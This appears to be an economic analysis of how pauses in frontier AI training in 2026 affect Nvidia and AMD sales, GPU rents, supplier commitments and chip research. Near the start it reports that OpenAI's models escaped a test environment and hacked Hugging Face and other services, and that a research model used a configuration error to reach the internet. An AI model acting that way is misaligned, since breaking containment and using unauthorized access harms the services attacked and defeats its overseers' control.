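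Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive if a halt slowed its revenue. It can pay for part of its leases by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest if it had issued the full amount.

Nvidia's August forecasts give a rough idea of how many orders depend on its financial backing of laboratories. For every $100 of sales in the current fiscal year, customers' forecasts implied demand for $200 the next year, of which Nvidia expected to supply about $170. Laboratories that needed its backing would account for about a quarter of the $170, or $42.50. Nvidia said the rest would go to customers with investment-grade credit ratings or to companies backed by such customers.

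If all the laboratories' $42.50 disappeared and nobody else changed plans, demand would fall to $157.50. Nvidia's sales would be 7% below its forecast but still far above the current year's. The unmet demand may be smaller than it looks, since buyers in a shortage sometimes ask for more than they expect to need. A loss of credit would reduce neoclouds' orders too. On these figures, though, the remaining buyers would together have to cut their planned purchases by more than a third before Nvidia's sales fell below the current year's.

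## What happened to chip demand when laboratories paused training in 2026?

Nvidia and AMD reported record sales for the months in which OpenAI paused some of its training. Those sales are only weak evidence about how a real halt would affect demand, because the pauses were short and covered little of the world's computing. Rents for accelerators fell in November, but a new American export rule probably contributed more to the drop than any pause did.

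### Four partial pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

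OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the large run's restart to 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that internal inference with its frontier models resumed the same day.

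Anthropic's delay has not ended. The company moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

| Pause | Work that stopped | Length | Has it ended? |
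|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Yes, by 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference with frontier models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | No; planned for January |

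OpenAI's posts do not include the number of chips affected, so this estimate is a generous upper limit. If the September pause had stopped all of OpenAI's research, which used about half of its computing in 2025, the company would have lost 1.5% of its annual computing, since 11 days is 3% of a year. OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025, so the loss would have been about 0.2% of the world's annual computing. An owner who expects to use a chip for five years loses 0.6% of its working life in 11 days, and would be unlikely to cancel an order over that.

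Anthropic's delay is longer but covers less work. If its next run used 160,000 H100s for three months, as a run the size of Grok 4 might, a six-week delay would free about 18,000 chip-years for other uses. That is 1.5% of the annual capacity of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The company has been short of computing capacity, so it probably found other work for the chips, and it will need them for the run in January anyway.

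The safeguards OpenAI introduced also require chips. The company estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. If that inference occupied a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, monitoring would need another 5% of the fleet, about as much as the company's final training runs may have used in 2025. OpenAI also planned to monitor Astra, its new flagship model, when customers used it. A halt that came with such requirements would therefore reduce chip demand by less than one would estimate from the training figures alone.

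### Share prices on 14 September

Chip shares fell after Amodei called for a much larger slowdown on Saturday 12 September and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him. On Monday morning Nvidia was down more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell were down 5% to 6%, Roytburg reports. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down almost 6%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6%. These are mid-morning prices and may have changed by the close.

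The split fits Luria's argument that hyperscalers could gain from a slowdown by spending less on chips. But other news that day was also bad for shares. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Higher borrowing costs make data centres more expensive to build, which could account for part of the fall in chip shares but does not easily explain why shares in three of the companies that build the most data centres rose. The gap between the two groups is therefore better evidence that investors were reacting to Amodei than the fall in chip shares is.

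Even so, the gap reflects only what investors expected, and they were not specifically considering a halt limited to training. Under some of the proposals being discussed, governments would have imposed a slowdown, and nobody could know which activities it would cover.

Later share prices are even harder to interpret. Nvidia's closing share price fell 31%, from $210.96 on a Friday in late October (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*) to $146 on 19 November (Newcomer, *After Anthropic Euphoria*). In the last eight days of that fall, Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his personal conduct, the US tightened its export rules, and the company reported its highest quarterly sales ever.

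### Record sales at Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October exceeded a forecast it made before Amodei's call. On 26 August it expected $108 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026), and it took in $115.8 billion, 7% more. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), which summarises the company's press release, reports that $107.6 billion of this came from data centres, 110% more than a year earlier. The quarter included all of OpenAI's September pause and the later weeks of the hold on its largest run.

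Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the following quarter. That is 12% more than in the quarter before, the same increase it had forecast in August. But Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) notes that the new quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. If Nvidia beat its forecast by 7% again, the weekly increase would be about 12%, still well below the previous quarter's 20%. Limited supply could cause the same slowdown as weaker demand, so the forecast doesn't show that buyers were losing interest.

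Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion at the end of October, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. These commitments would have been a large risk if Nvidia had expected the pauses to grow into a long fall in orders, and it knows more about its customers' plans than outsiders do. However, memory was scarce, and Nvidia may have wanted to secure supplies before its competitors did.

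AMD reported revenue of $13.4 billion for its third quarter, 45% more than a year earlier. Data-centre revenue nearly doubled to $8.5 billion, though that includes ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026) reports a forecast of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter, with data-centre sales growing by roughly half. That would bring them to about $12.8 billion.

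AMD's forecast for 2027 is more useful here than its past sales. Lisa Su, its chief executive, said in early November that revenue would grow by more than 80% and that AI sales to data centres would grow faster than she had projected 90 days earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of its first pause, Amodei's call and the September pause all came within those 90 days. Su evidently did not expect the slowdown to reduce AMD's sales much, although AMD was introducing a new line of accelerators, the MI450, which could win customers from Nvidia even if total demand stopped growing.

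### Why sales would react late

The research firm Counterpoint says contracts would delay any effect of a slowdown by about six months. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver, so their revenue in one quarter depends largely on orders from earlier quarters.

Delivery times in late November suggest a similar or longer delay. New orders for Nvidia's B300 took 26 to 40 weeks, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which cites the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. With those delivery times, an order that a buyer decided not to place on 14 September would have arrived between mid-March and late June 2027. The missing sale would first show in Nvidia's results for the quarter that begins in February, which the company would normally report in May.

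Demand could also fall without reducing sales, because there is a queue for chips. In August Nvidia called its forecast for the next fiscal year "supply-constrained", and its figures at the time implied that buyers could cut their planned purchases by 15% before it sold any less.

A modest effect on sales would be hard to see even without a queue. Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October were 7% above the forecast it had made two months before the quarter ended. Final training runs probably account for less than 7% of the world's computing. If a halt had reduced Nvidia's sales by 3%, the company would still have beaten its forecast, and outsiders could not have detected the loss.

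### Rents before and after mid-November

Rental prices can react much faster than sales because a company with spare chips can offer them at once, and a customer who rents by the hour can leave the same day. If the OpenAI pauses had put many chips on the rental market, prices should have fallen in August or September.

The available figures show no sign that demand fell, though they don't track prices week by week. In late October, after both pauses, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published data from Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices. Since January, rents had risen 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for the newer B200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Andreessen Horowitz may have an interest in reporting strong demand, since many venture capital firms have invested heavily in AI. On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress said that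 customers renewing multi-year leases on the older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

By the end of November, several sources were reporting lower prices. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on 30 November, described server suppliers offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* repeats that article's main figures, which the table lists alongside the earlier increases.

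| Chip | Type of rent | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Not specified | January to late October | +160% | Ornn, via Andreessen Horowitz |
| B200 | Not specified | January to late October | +120% | Ornn, via Andreessen Horowitz |
| B300 | Not specified | Introduction to mid-November | More than +60% | Nvidia |
| B200 | Hourly, on demand | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% | Ornn, via NOWnews |
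| B300 | Hourly | Late October to after the export rule | −7% | Liquid Compute, via Mint |
| Two Blackwell chips | Leases of three to five years | October average to late November | Up to −20% | Chief executive of Featherless AI, via NOWnews |
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips | Leases of several years | "Recent weeks" in November | −30% to −40% | Unnamed executive, via NOWnews |

The on-demand figures show a small correction. If the B200's rental price had risen from 100 in January to 220 in late October and then fallen by 8.8%, it would still have been about 201, twice its January level. Prices had recovered slightly in the last days before the report.

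The falls in rents on long leases matter more for new orders, which depend on expected rents over several years. They are also the least certain figures in the table. One comes from a single company's negotiations and the other from an anonymous executive at an inference provider, who would benefit from lower rents. Lower rents on new leases do not affect existing contracts, so owners who had already leased out their chips would not lose income immediately.

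At a GPU contract trading event held by Haight Street Compute, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some AI companies were trying to transfer capacity they had already agreed to rent. SpaceX had cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips by about 30%. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the world still had far too little computing infrastructure, while the investor Michael Burry warned that prices could fall further.

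### The export rule

The best-documented cause of this surplus is a US rule unrelated to training pauses. The Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's best chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, and it took effect three days later. According to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and other countries now need a US licence to buy advanced American chips if they provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese customers. They have 90 days to comply.

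Owners soon began looking for other customers. Sellers were discussing deals for thousands of B300s, and Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the increase in listings was directly linked to the rule. One company had given the restrictions as its reason for selling. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which publishes the B300 price in the table, said operators who had served Chinese customers were trying to redirect their capacity to American buyers.

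New chips also needed other buyers. Dell and Supermicro told customers in four Southeast Asian countries that they could no longer ship their orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Backers put on hold a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for serving ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. These disruptions could explain why suppliers had unsold servers while other customers waited up to 40 weeks for a B300. A server already built for a Malaysian data centre may be available immediately, while a new order has to wait to be built. The long waits could also mean that Nvidia was making fewer B300s as it moved production to Rubin.

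Nvidia had already made some Southeast Asian capacity harder to rent out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites another Financial Times report, according to which Nvidia had told cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to companies outside China. The requirement applied to new deals, and Nvidia had not confirmed it. One Singapore-based group said it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the US.

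But the rule can't account for everything. Ornn's figure for the B200 gives only the total fall from 8 November, eight days before the announcement, to 24 November, so some of the decline may have come before the announcement. Lenders were becoming more cautious in the same weeks, and customers' spending on tokens had been growing slowly since August. The arrival of Rubin probably mattered too, particularly for long leases, because a customer who leases a Blackwell chip for five years has to compete for most of that time with companies using better chips.

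Anthropic's delay was the only pause that coincided with the fall in rents. The chips it had set aside for pre-training from November might have become available that month, although Amodei did not announce the delay until the 30th. Freedom Bunker mentions a report that Anthropic had returned 50,000 H200s, apparently to SpaceX. That would be about 4% of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic might have wanted fewer chips because of the delay, or it might have replaced old chips with newer ones from its other contracts. Nothing published so far links the returned chips to the delay, and a surplus of H200s would not directly explain lower rents for Blackwell chips.

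The export shock is in some ways a better model of a halt than the pauses are. It suddenly left the owners of many chips without the customers they had bought them for. Within about two weeks, it had brought used chips onto the market, interrupted some loans and probably lowered rents. A training-only halt might do the same, but it would also leave spare chips with American laboratories, the customers to whom Southeast Asian operators now hope to rent. Newcomer adds that AMD's sales to Asian cloud companies serving China were at risk. AMD could not have taken this into account in its early November forecast.

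Some investors expect the effect on orders to come later. Freedom Bunker quotes Jeremy Elster, who covers European industrial companies at Goldman Sachs, as saying that a temporary gap in data-centre orders during 2027 had become the "base case". If that gap appears, sales figures alone won't show whether the pauses, the export rule or the credit strain caused it, because it will follow all three by about the same interval.

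### What an informative test would need

A useful test would need a halt longer than the wait for chips, which in late 2026 meant at least nine months and preferably well over a year. Buyers would also have to expect the halt to last, or they might still order chips for the next large training run.

Frontier training would stop only if all the leading developers stopped at the same threshold. When OpenAI paused alone, a rival could have rented any chips it gave up, so total orders might not have changed even if OpenAI had cancelled all its orders.

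Researchers would then need figures for new orders, which companies do not report as clearly as sales. They can be calculated from a chipmaker's order book:

new orders = deliveries + order book at the end − order book at the start,

after subtracting any cancellations. Suppose a chipmaker delivers $100 billion of chips in a quarter while its order book shrinks from $400 billion to $340 billion. Its revenue may be the highest ever, but customers have ordered only $40 billion of new chips.

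The orders would also have to be broken down by chip type and delivery date. Orders for decode chips such as Nvidia's LPU make a useful comparison because nobody buys them to train large models. If GPU orders fell during a halt while LPU orders kept growing, the loss of training would be the likely cause. If both fell, tighter credit or weaker demand for inference would be more likely. Finally, the laboratories would have to disclose how many chips the halt had freed and how they were then used, because freed chips can temporarily replace new orders.

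## Would inference revenue pay for chip research, and would training benefit?

Nvidia could lose half of its data-centre revenue and still earn several times as much gross profit as it spends on research. New chip factories would be at greater risk, because the industry needs them only when orders grow. Research paid for by inference would also make training cheaper, but it would probably reduce the cost of inference much more.

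### Where the money from a chip sale goes

Data centres provided more than 92% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. For every $100 of sales, the company spent about $25 on production, $7.30 on research and $1.40 on sales and administration, which left about $66 of operating profit (Nvidia, 2026). Gross profit, which is revenue minus production costs, was $72.1 billion, about ten times the $7.05 billion spent on research.

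Nvidia's research spending has grown more slowly than its sales. It fell from 9.9% of revenue in fiscal 2025 to 8.6% in fiscal 2026, the year to January 2026, when Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research (Nvidia, 2026). In the July quarter it was 7.3%. Nvidia can clearly afford to spend more. In the six months to July it spent $13.4 billion on research, $45.3 billion on dividends and share buybacks, and $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. It could cut dividends, buybacks and investments before research, although some of the companies it invests in are laboratories that use its chips.

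ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia has committed $102 billion to cloud services and data-centre leases for its own research. That research includes AI models and software for self-driving cars as well as chip design and testing. Nvidia can't quickly give up computing it has agreed to rent, so in a slump it might have to spend less on staff or prototypes instead. But a halt might also free computing that Nvidia had meant to use for training large models, which it could then use for chip design.

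Most of the $25 in production costs goes to suppliers. TSMC makes the processors, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These companies fund their research and factories with what Nvidia and other chip designers pay them. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips at lower prices, its suppliers' revenue might hardly change, but if it sold fewer chips, they would lose revenue too.

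### Cutting Nvidia's revenue by up to three-quarters

How much Nvidia's gross profit falls also depends on why revenue falls. If customers buy fewer chips, production costs fall too, and Nvidia can keep about 75% of its remaining revenue as gross profit. If customers buy the same number of chips at lower prices, production costs stay at $24.1 billion a quarter and gross profit falls by the full amount of the lost revenue.

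The table starts from the July quarter. It assumes that Nvidia keeps spending $7.05 billion on research and that its other products, such as gaming chips, still bring in $7.2 billion.

| Fall in data-centre revenue | Total revenue | Gross profit if Nvidia sells fewer chips | As a multiple of research | Gross profit if prices fall | As a multiple of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $96.2 billion | $72.1 billion | 10.2 | $72.1 billion | 10.2 |
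| 25% | $74.0 billion | $55.5 billion | 7.9 | $49.9 billion | 7.1 |
| 50% | $51.7 billion | $38.8 billion | 5.5 | $27.6 billion | 3.9 |
| 75% | $29.5 billion | $22.1 billion | 3.1 | $5.4 billion | 0.8 |

Nvidia could pay for its research out of gross profit in every case except a 75% fall in data-centre revenue caused entirely by lower prices. A 50% fall is plausible, since a halt that freed a fifth of all chips could halve orders for a year. A 75% fall would probably require something more, such as lenders withdrawing from neoclouds at the same time.

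Inference customers might push prices down even without a halt. The venture investor Paul Kedrosky told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that Nvidia's margins would have to shrink as inference became more important. Companies that sell inference need cheap hardware to make a profit, and more chipmakers can supply it. Nvidia's margins had not shrunk by the quarter to October, for which it reported a gross margin of 74.8%. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects 71% to 72% in the current quarter, but that the drop is due to higher component costs and Nvidia plans new prices to recover part of it.

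The table is too favourable because production costs in it fall with sales, whereas Nvidia has already committed to buy $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in its next fiscal year. If Nvidia had four quarters like the July quarter, but with half the data-centre revenue, it would take in about $207 billion. After paying its suppliers, it would have about $4 billion left to cover a research budget of $28 billion.

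Nvidia could still get through such a year. It held $57 billion in cash and debt securities in July, could stop buying back shares, and would own components it might use later. It would also have more money to spare if the halt came next fiscal year, when it forecasts that revenue will rise by about 75% to roughly $740 billion. Half that revenue would leave $167 billion after the committed purchases, nearly six times its research budget.

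### Whether Nvidia would want to spend it

Even if Nvidia could still afford chip research, it would have less reason to do it if sales fell. Suppose a new chip costs $20 billion to develop and raises gross profit by 10%. At the July rate, that would add about $29 billion a year, and the project would recover its cost in eight months. If Nvidia sold three-quarters fewer data-centre chips, the same project would add only $8.8 billion a year and take over two years to recover its cost.

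That may still be worth doing, but Nvidia would probably drop projects with smaller benefits. It might release new generations less often, because each one would have to sell for longer to cover its costs. But competition would discourage it from waiting too long. AMD, Cerebras and the hyperscalers' own chip designers want Nvidia's inference customers, so falling a generation behind could cost Nvidia much more than 10% of its gross profit.

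Hyperscalers have another reason to keep funding chip research. Google and Amazon design chips partly to spend less on Nvidia's, and a company that runs a lot of inference saves money with a better chip even if it never sells one. Their other businesses could fund the research through a slump that made chip design unattractive to an independent start-up.

### Fiscal 2023, when revenue was flat

Nvidia increased its research spending during one recent slump. In fiscal 2023, which ended in January 2023, its revenue was $26.97 billion, almost the same as the year before. Its gross margin fell from 64.9% to 56.9%, and its operating profit fell by 58%. Yet research spending rose by 39% to $7.3 billion. Total operating expenses rose by 50%, or by 31% on the company's adjusted measure, which excludes pay in shares and some unusual costs.

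Gross profit that year was only about 2.1 times research spending, a lower ratio than in every stress-test case except a 75% fall caused by lower prices. Sales weakened during the year, and Nvidia's revenue in the last quarter was 21% lower than a year earlier. In the quarter to April 2023, revenue was still down 13%, while research spending was up 16% (Nvidia, 2023).

The following year, Nvidia's revenue rose by 126% to $60.9 billion, but its operating expenses rose by only 2%. The increase was small partly because expenses in fiscal 2023 had included a $1.35 billion charge for abandoning its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Without that charge, expenses would have risen by about 16%. Over these two years, then, Nvidia's spending followed its plans for future products more than its current sales.

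But the slump was mainly in graphics, where revenue fell by 25%, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the annual report. Revenue from computing and networking, which includes AI chips, rose by 36%. Nvidia was therefore spending more on research while the market for AI chips was growing. A halt would instead reduce sales in the market that most of its research now serves.

The fiscal 2023 downturn was also mild and short. Revenue stopped growing for a year, whereas in the stress test it falls by up to three-quarters. Managers who expected a quick recovery were right. They would have less reason to be patient in a halt that might last six months or six years.

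In the same year, Nvidia wrote down $2.17 billion of inventory, equal to 8% of its revenue, because it had more than it expected to sell at a good price. Its commitments to suppliers are now far larger. Nvidia reported $50.3 billion of them in the autumn of 2025, and the total grew almost eightfold over the next year.

### Why factories are more exposed

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or ten million, but factory capacity has to match the number sold. If orders stay level, chipmakers can fill them with their existing factories and need to invest only in replacing or upgrading equipment. Spending on new factories depends on growth in orders, just as orders depend on growth in computing.

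In the earlier example of a halt that freed 20% of all chips, companies ordered 30 chips in the first year instead of 60, and 72 in the second instead of 90. Suppose the factories could make 60 chips a year when the halt began. To fill the second year's orders, they would need to add capacity for 12 more chips a year, instead of the 30 more they would have needed without the halt. The halt therefore reduces second-year orders by 20%, but reduces the need for new capacity by 60%.

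Suppliers also spend more on factories than on research. In recent years, TSMC has spent several times as much on plant and equipment as on research. A company short of cash can save a lot by waiting until orders recover to install machines in a half-finished building. Breaking up a research team saves less, and the company may not get its engineers back.

Nvidia's purchase commitments would protect its suppliers for a while. According to Tom's Hardware, $92 billion of the purchases fall in the fiscal year after next, and only $26 billion after that. A factory begun now would take four to five years to build, so it would open in 2030 or 2031, when hardly any of these commitments would remain.

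Nvidia also helps pay for its suppliers' expansion. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor and investments of billions more at SPIL. Both companies do advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. Kinsus, which makes the substrates beneath those units, plans to increase its output for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Colette Kress has said Nvidia could pay suppliers in advance to speed up such work. If a halt lowered Nvidia's forecasts, the company would have little reason to offer more of this money.

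A pause in factory building would limit the benefits of research. TSMC might develop a process for making smaller transistors, but chip designers could not use it until a factory had the necessary machines. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years. Laboratories that resumed training after a long halt might therefore face a long wait to buy chips with much better designs.

### What inference customers would pay to improve

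Companies that buy chips only for inference would pay for features that make answers cheaper or faster. Nvidia has already spent heavily on a chip with this purpose, Groq's LPU, which is unsuitable for training large models. Nvidia's cash-flow statements list $13 billion paid to Groq under the deal in fiscal 2026 and another $2.9 billion in the July quarter. Together, these payments equal 86% of Nvidia's research spending in fiscal 2026.

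Some inference money would go to central processing units (CPUs), which run agents' tools, rather than to accelerators. According to Mint, Meta said in February 2026 that it would install thousands of Nvidia's Vera CPUs without GPUs. Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double next fiscal year, but better CPUs would do almost nothing for pre-training.

Other improvements would help both kinds of work. The table gives rough judgements based on what each task demands from a chip.

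| Improvement | Benefit to inference | Benefit to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Higher memory bandwidth | Large, especially in decode | Small where arithmetic is the limit |
| More memory per chip | Large for long conversations and many users | Moderate; the model fits on fewer chips |
| Faster 4-bit arithmetic | Large in prefill | Moderate; some calculations need more bits |
| Advanced packaging | Large | Large |
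| Higher network bandwidth | Moderate | Large |
| Lower network latency | Large in decode | Small to moderate |
| Chips that keep weights in SRAM | Large for fast answers | Very small |
| Smaller transistors | Large | Large |

Packaging and smaller transistors help training so much because chip designers can use them for whatever they want. A larger package, for example, has room for more processors, more memory or both. HBM research, such as Nvidia's multiyear partnership with SK hynix, would mostly benefit decode.

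### How much of an inference gain has reached training

Nvidia's and Amazon's comparisons of Vera Rubin with Blackwell give some idea of how closely gains in training and inference are linked. Nvidia projects a tenfold gain in inference and a fourfold gain in training, while Amazon found a 2.5-fold gain in inference and an almost twofold gain in training. If Amazon's gains kept the same ratio on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold improvement in inference would bring nearly a sixfold improvement in training.

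Both comparisons probably overstate the gain for training during a halt. Nvidia measures the training saving in GPUs, not dollars, so a higher price per GPU would make the saving in dollars smaller. More importantly, Nvidia designed Rubin for customers who wanted to do both training and inference. If nobody could order chips for frontier training, designers would have less reason to include 16-bit arithmetic or networks that link tens of thousands of chips.

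They might keep some of those features anyway. Permitted training runs and recommender systems would still need them, and buyers might pay extra for a chip they could use for training after the halt. Stratechery expects Nvidia's present design to keep dominating training even as inference moves to cheaper memory. If that split occurred during a long halt, training chips would become a small specialised market, and their sales would have to cover more of their development costs.

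Advertised inference gains can also include improvements that have little to do with the chip. Nvidia cites benchmark results in which running agents costs 35 times less on Blackwell Ultra than on the older Hopper generation. Better serving software and lower precision probably account for much of that difference. Pre-training could use only part of the gain, so inference prices would be a poor guide to the cost of a training run after a halt.

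### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning benefits more directly from inference chips because it depends on rollouts. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how much of their reinforcement-learning time rollouts take, but the efficiency figures that Denain and Wu assumed in their study of training costs allow a rough estimate.

At two operations per weight to generate a token and six to learn from it, rollouts account for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every token. They take much more than a quarter of the time, because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic unused. If u is the share of peak speed that the chips reach over the whole process, and v the share they reach during the updates, then the fraction of time spent on rollouts is

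φ = 1 − 0.75 × u/v.

Updates resemble pre-training, so v might be about 25%, the middle of Denain and Wu's range. Their range for reinforcement learning puts u between 5% and 20%. Rollouts would then take 85% of the time if u is 5%, 70% if it is 10% and 40% if it is 20%. These figures mainly follow from Denain and Wu's assumptions and are not measurements.

The share also varies with the method. It rises if developers discard rollouts that teach the model little, such as attempts at a problem it always solves, and falls if they reuse rollouts for several updates. As tasks get longer, rollouts tend to take more of the time, because an agent may spend hours on one attempt and have to wait for its tools.

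Fast decode chips could speed up the slowest rollouts. If a batch contains 1,000 rollouts and a few are ten times as long as the rest, most of the chips finish early and, unless the software gives them other work, sit idle until those few are complete. A developer could move the long rollouts to LPUs. Better CPUs would also help by speeding up the agents' tools.

In reinforcement learning, one group of chips can generate text (the rollouts) while another adjusts the weights and regularly sends the first group a new copy. Inference chips bought to serve customers during a halt could therefore take over a large part of reinforcement learning once the halt ended. If the halt exempted reinforcement learning, developers could use the chips this way from the start, and models would improve during the halt instead of suddenly after it.

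### A chip that helps inference more

Suppose Nvidia releases a chip during a halt with four times the memory bandwidth of the old one and 1.5 times the arithmetic speed, and charges 25% more for it. Decode depends on bandwidth, so inference per dollar improves by a factor of 4/1.25 = 3.2, while pre-training per dollar, which depends on arithmetic speed, improves by a factor of only 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. These figures leave out the costs of electricity and buildings.

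To find how much larger a training run an unchanged budget would buy, let a be the gain in pre-training and b the gain in inference. Let ρ be the share of the old run's cost that went to reinforcement learning, and φ the share of that which went to rollouts. Rollouts get cheaper by a factor of b and everything else by a factor of a, so the new run can be larger by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1 − ρφ)/a + ρφ/b].

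If the run is all pre-training, S is 1.2. If reinforcement learning makes up half the run's cost and rollouts make up 70% of that half, ρφ is 0.35 and S is about 1.5. The table assumes the same 70% rollout share throughout. Its last column adds a second generation with the same gains, as might happen in a four-year halt.

| What the money buys | Gain after one generation | Gain after two generations |
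|---|---|---|
| Inference | × 3.2 | × 10.2 |
| Training run, all pre-training | × 1.2 | × 1.4 |
| Training run, half reinforcement learning by cost | × 1.5 | × 2.1 |
| Training run, 90% reinforcement learning by cost | × 2.0 | × 3.1 |

After four years, inference costs a tenth as much, but the developer can afford a training run only 1.4 to 3.1 times as large. If price-performance had doubled every two years for all uses, the run could be four times as large. Further gains in inference alone would hardly increase the size of run the developer can afford. For the run that is half reinforcement learning, making rollouts free would raise the two-generation figure only from 2.1 to 2.2, because the rest of the work would cost as much as before.

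Lower profit margins could add to the overhang without any research. A chip that costs Nvidia $25 to make sells for $100 at a 75% margin but for only $58 at the 56.9% margin of fiscal 2023, so a developer could buy 1.7 times as many chips for the same money. Combined with two generations of the new design, that would allow a pre-training run about 2.5 times as large as the last one before the halt. But if several laboratories ordered chips for frontier runs as soon as the halt ended, they would bid against one another, and Nvidia could raise its margin again.

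### More copies of a slightly larger model

Cheap inference would matter after a halt even if training runs had grown little. A reader commented on the AI Impacts essay that a model three times as large costs about nine times as much to train but only three times as much to run. The larger model needs three times as many operations per token, and developers usually train it on about three times as many tokens. Training cost therefore grows with the square of model size, while inference cost grows in proportion to it.

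In the two-generation example, a pre-training budget that buys 1.44 times as many operations allows a model 1.2 times as large. Each token from that model takes 1.2 times as much computation, but inference per dollar has improved 10.2-fold. The developer could therefore generate about 8.5 times as many tokens per dollar as with the old model on the old chips.

A developer could use cheap inference to run more AI agents on its own research. AI Impacts lists AI tools that speed up research as one way AI progress leads to more progress. Developers could do this during the halt with existing models, unless the rules restricted internal use. When the halt ended, they could run far more copies of a somewhat better model on the same work, and progress might speed up considerably even though the first new training run was not much bigger than the last.
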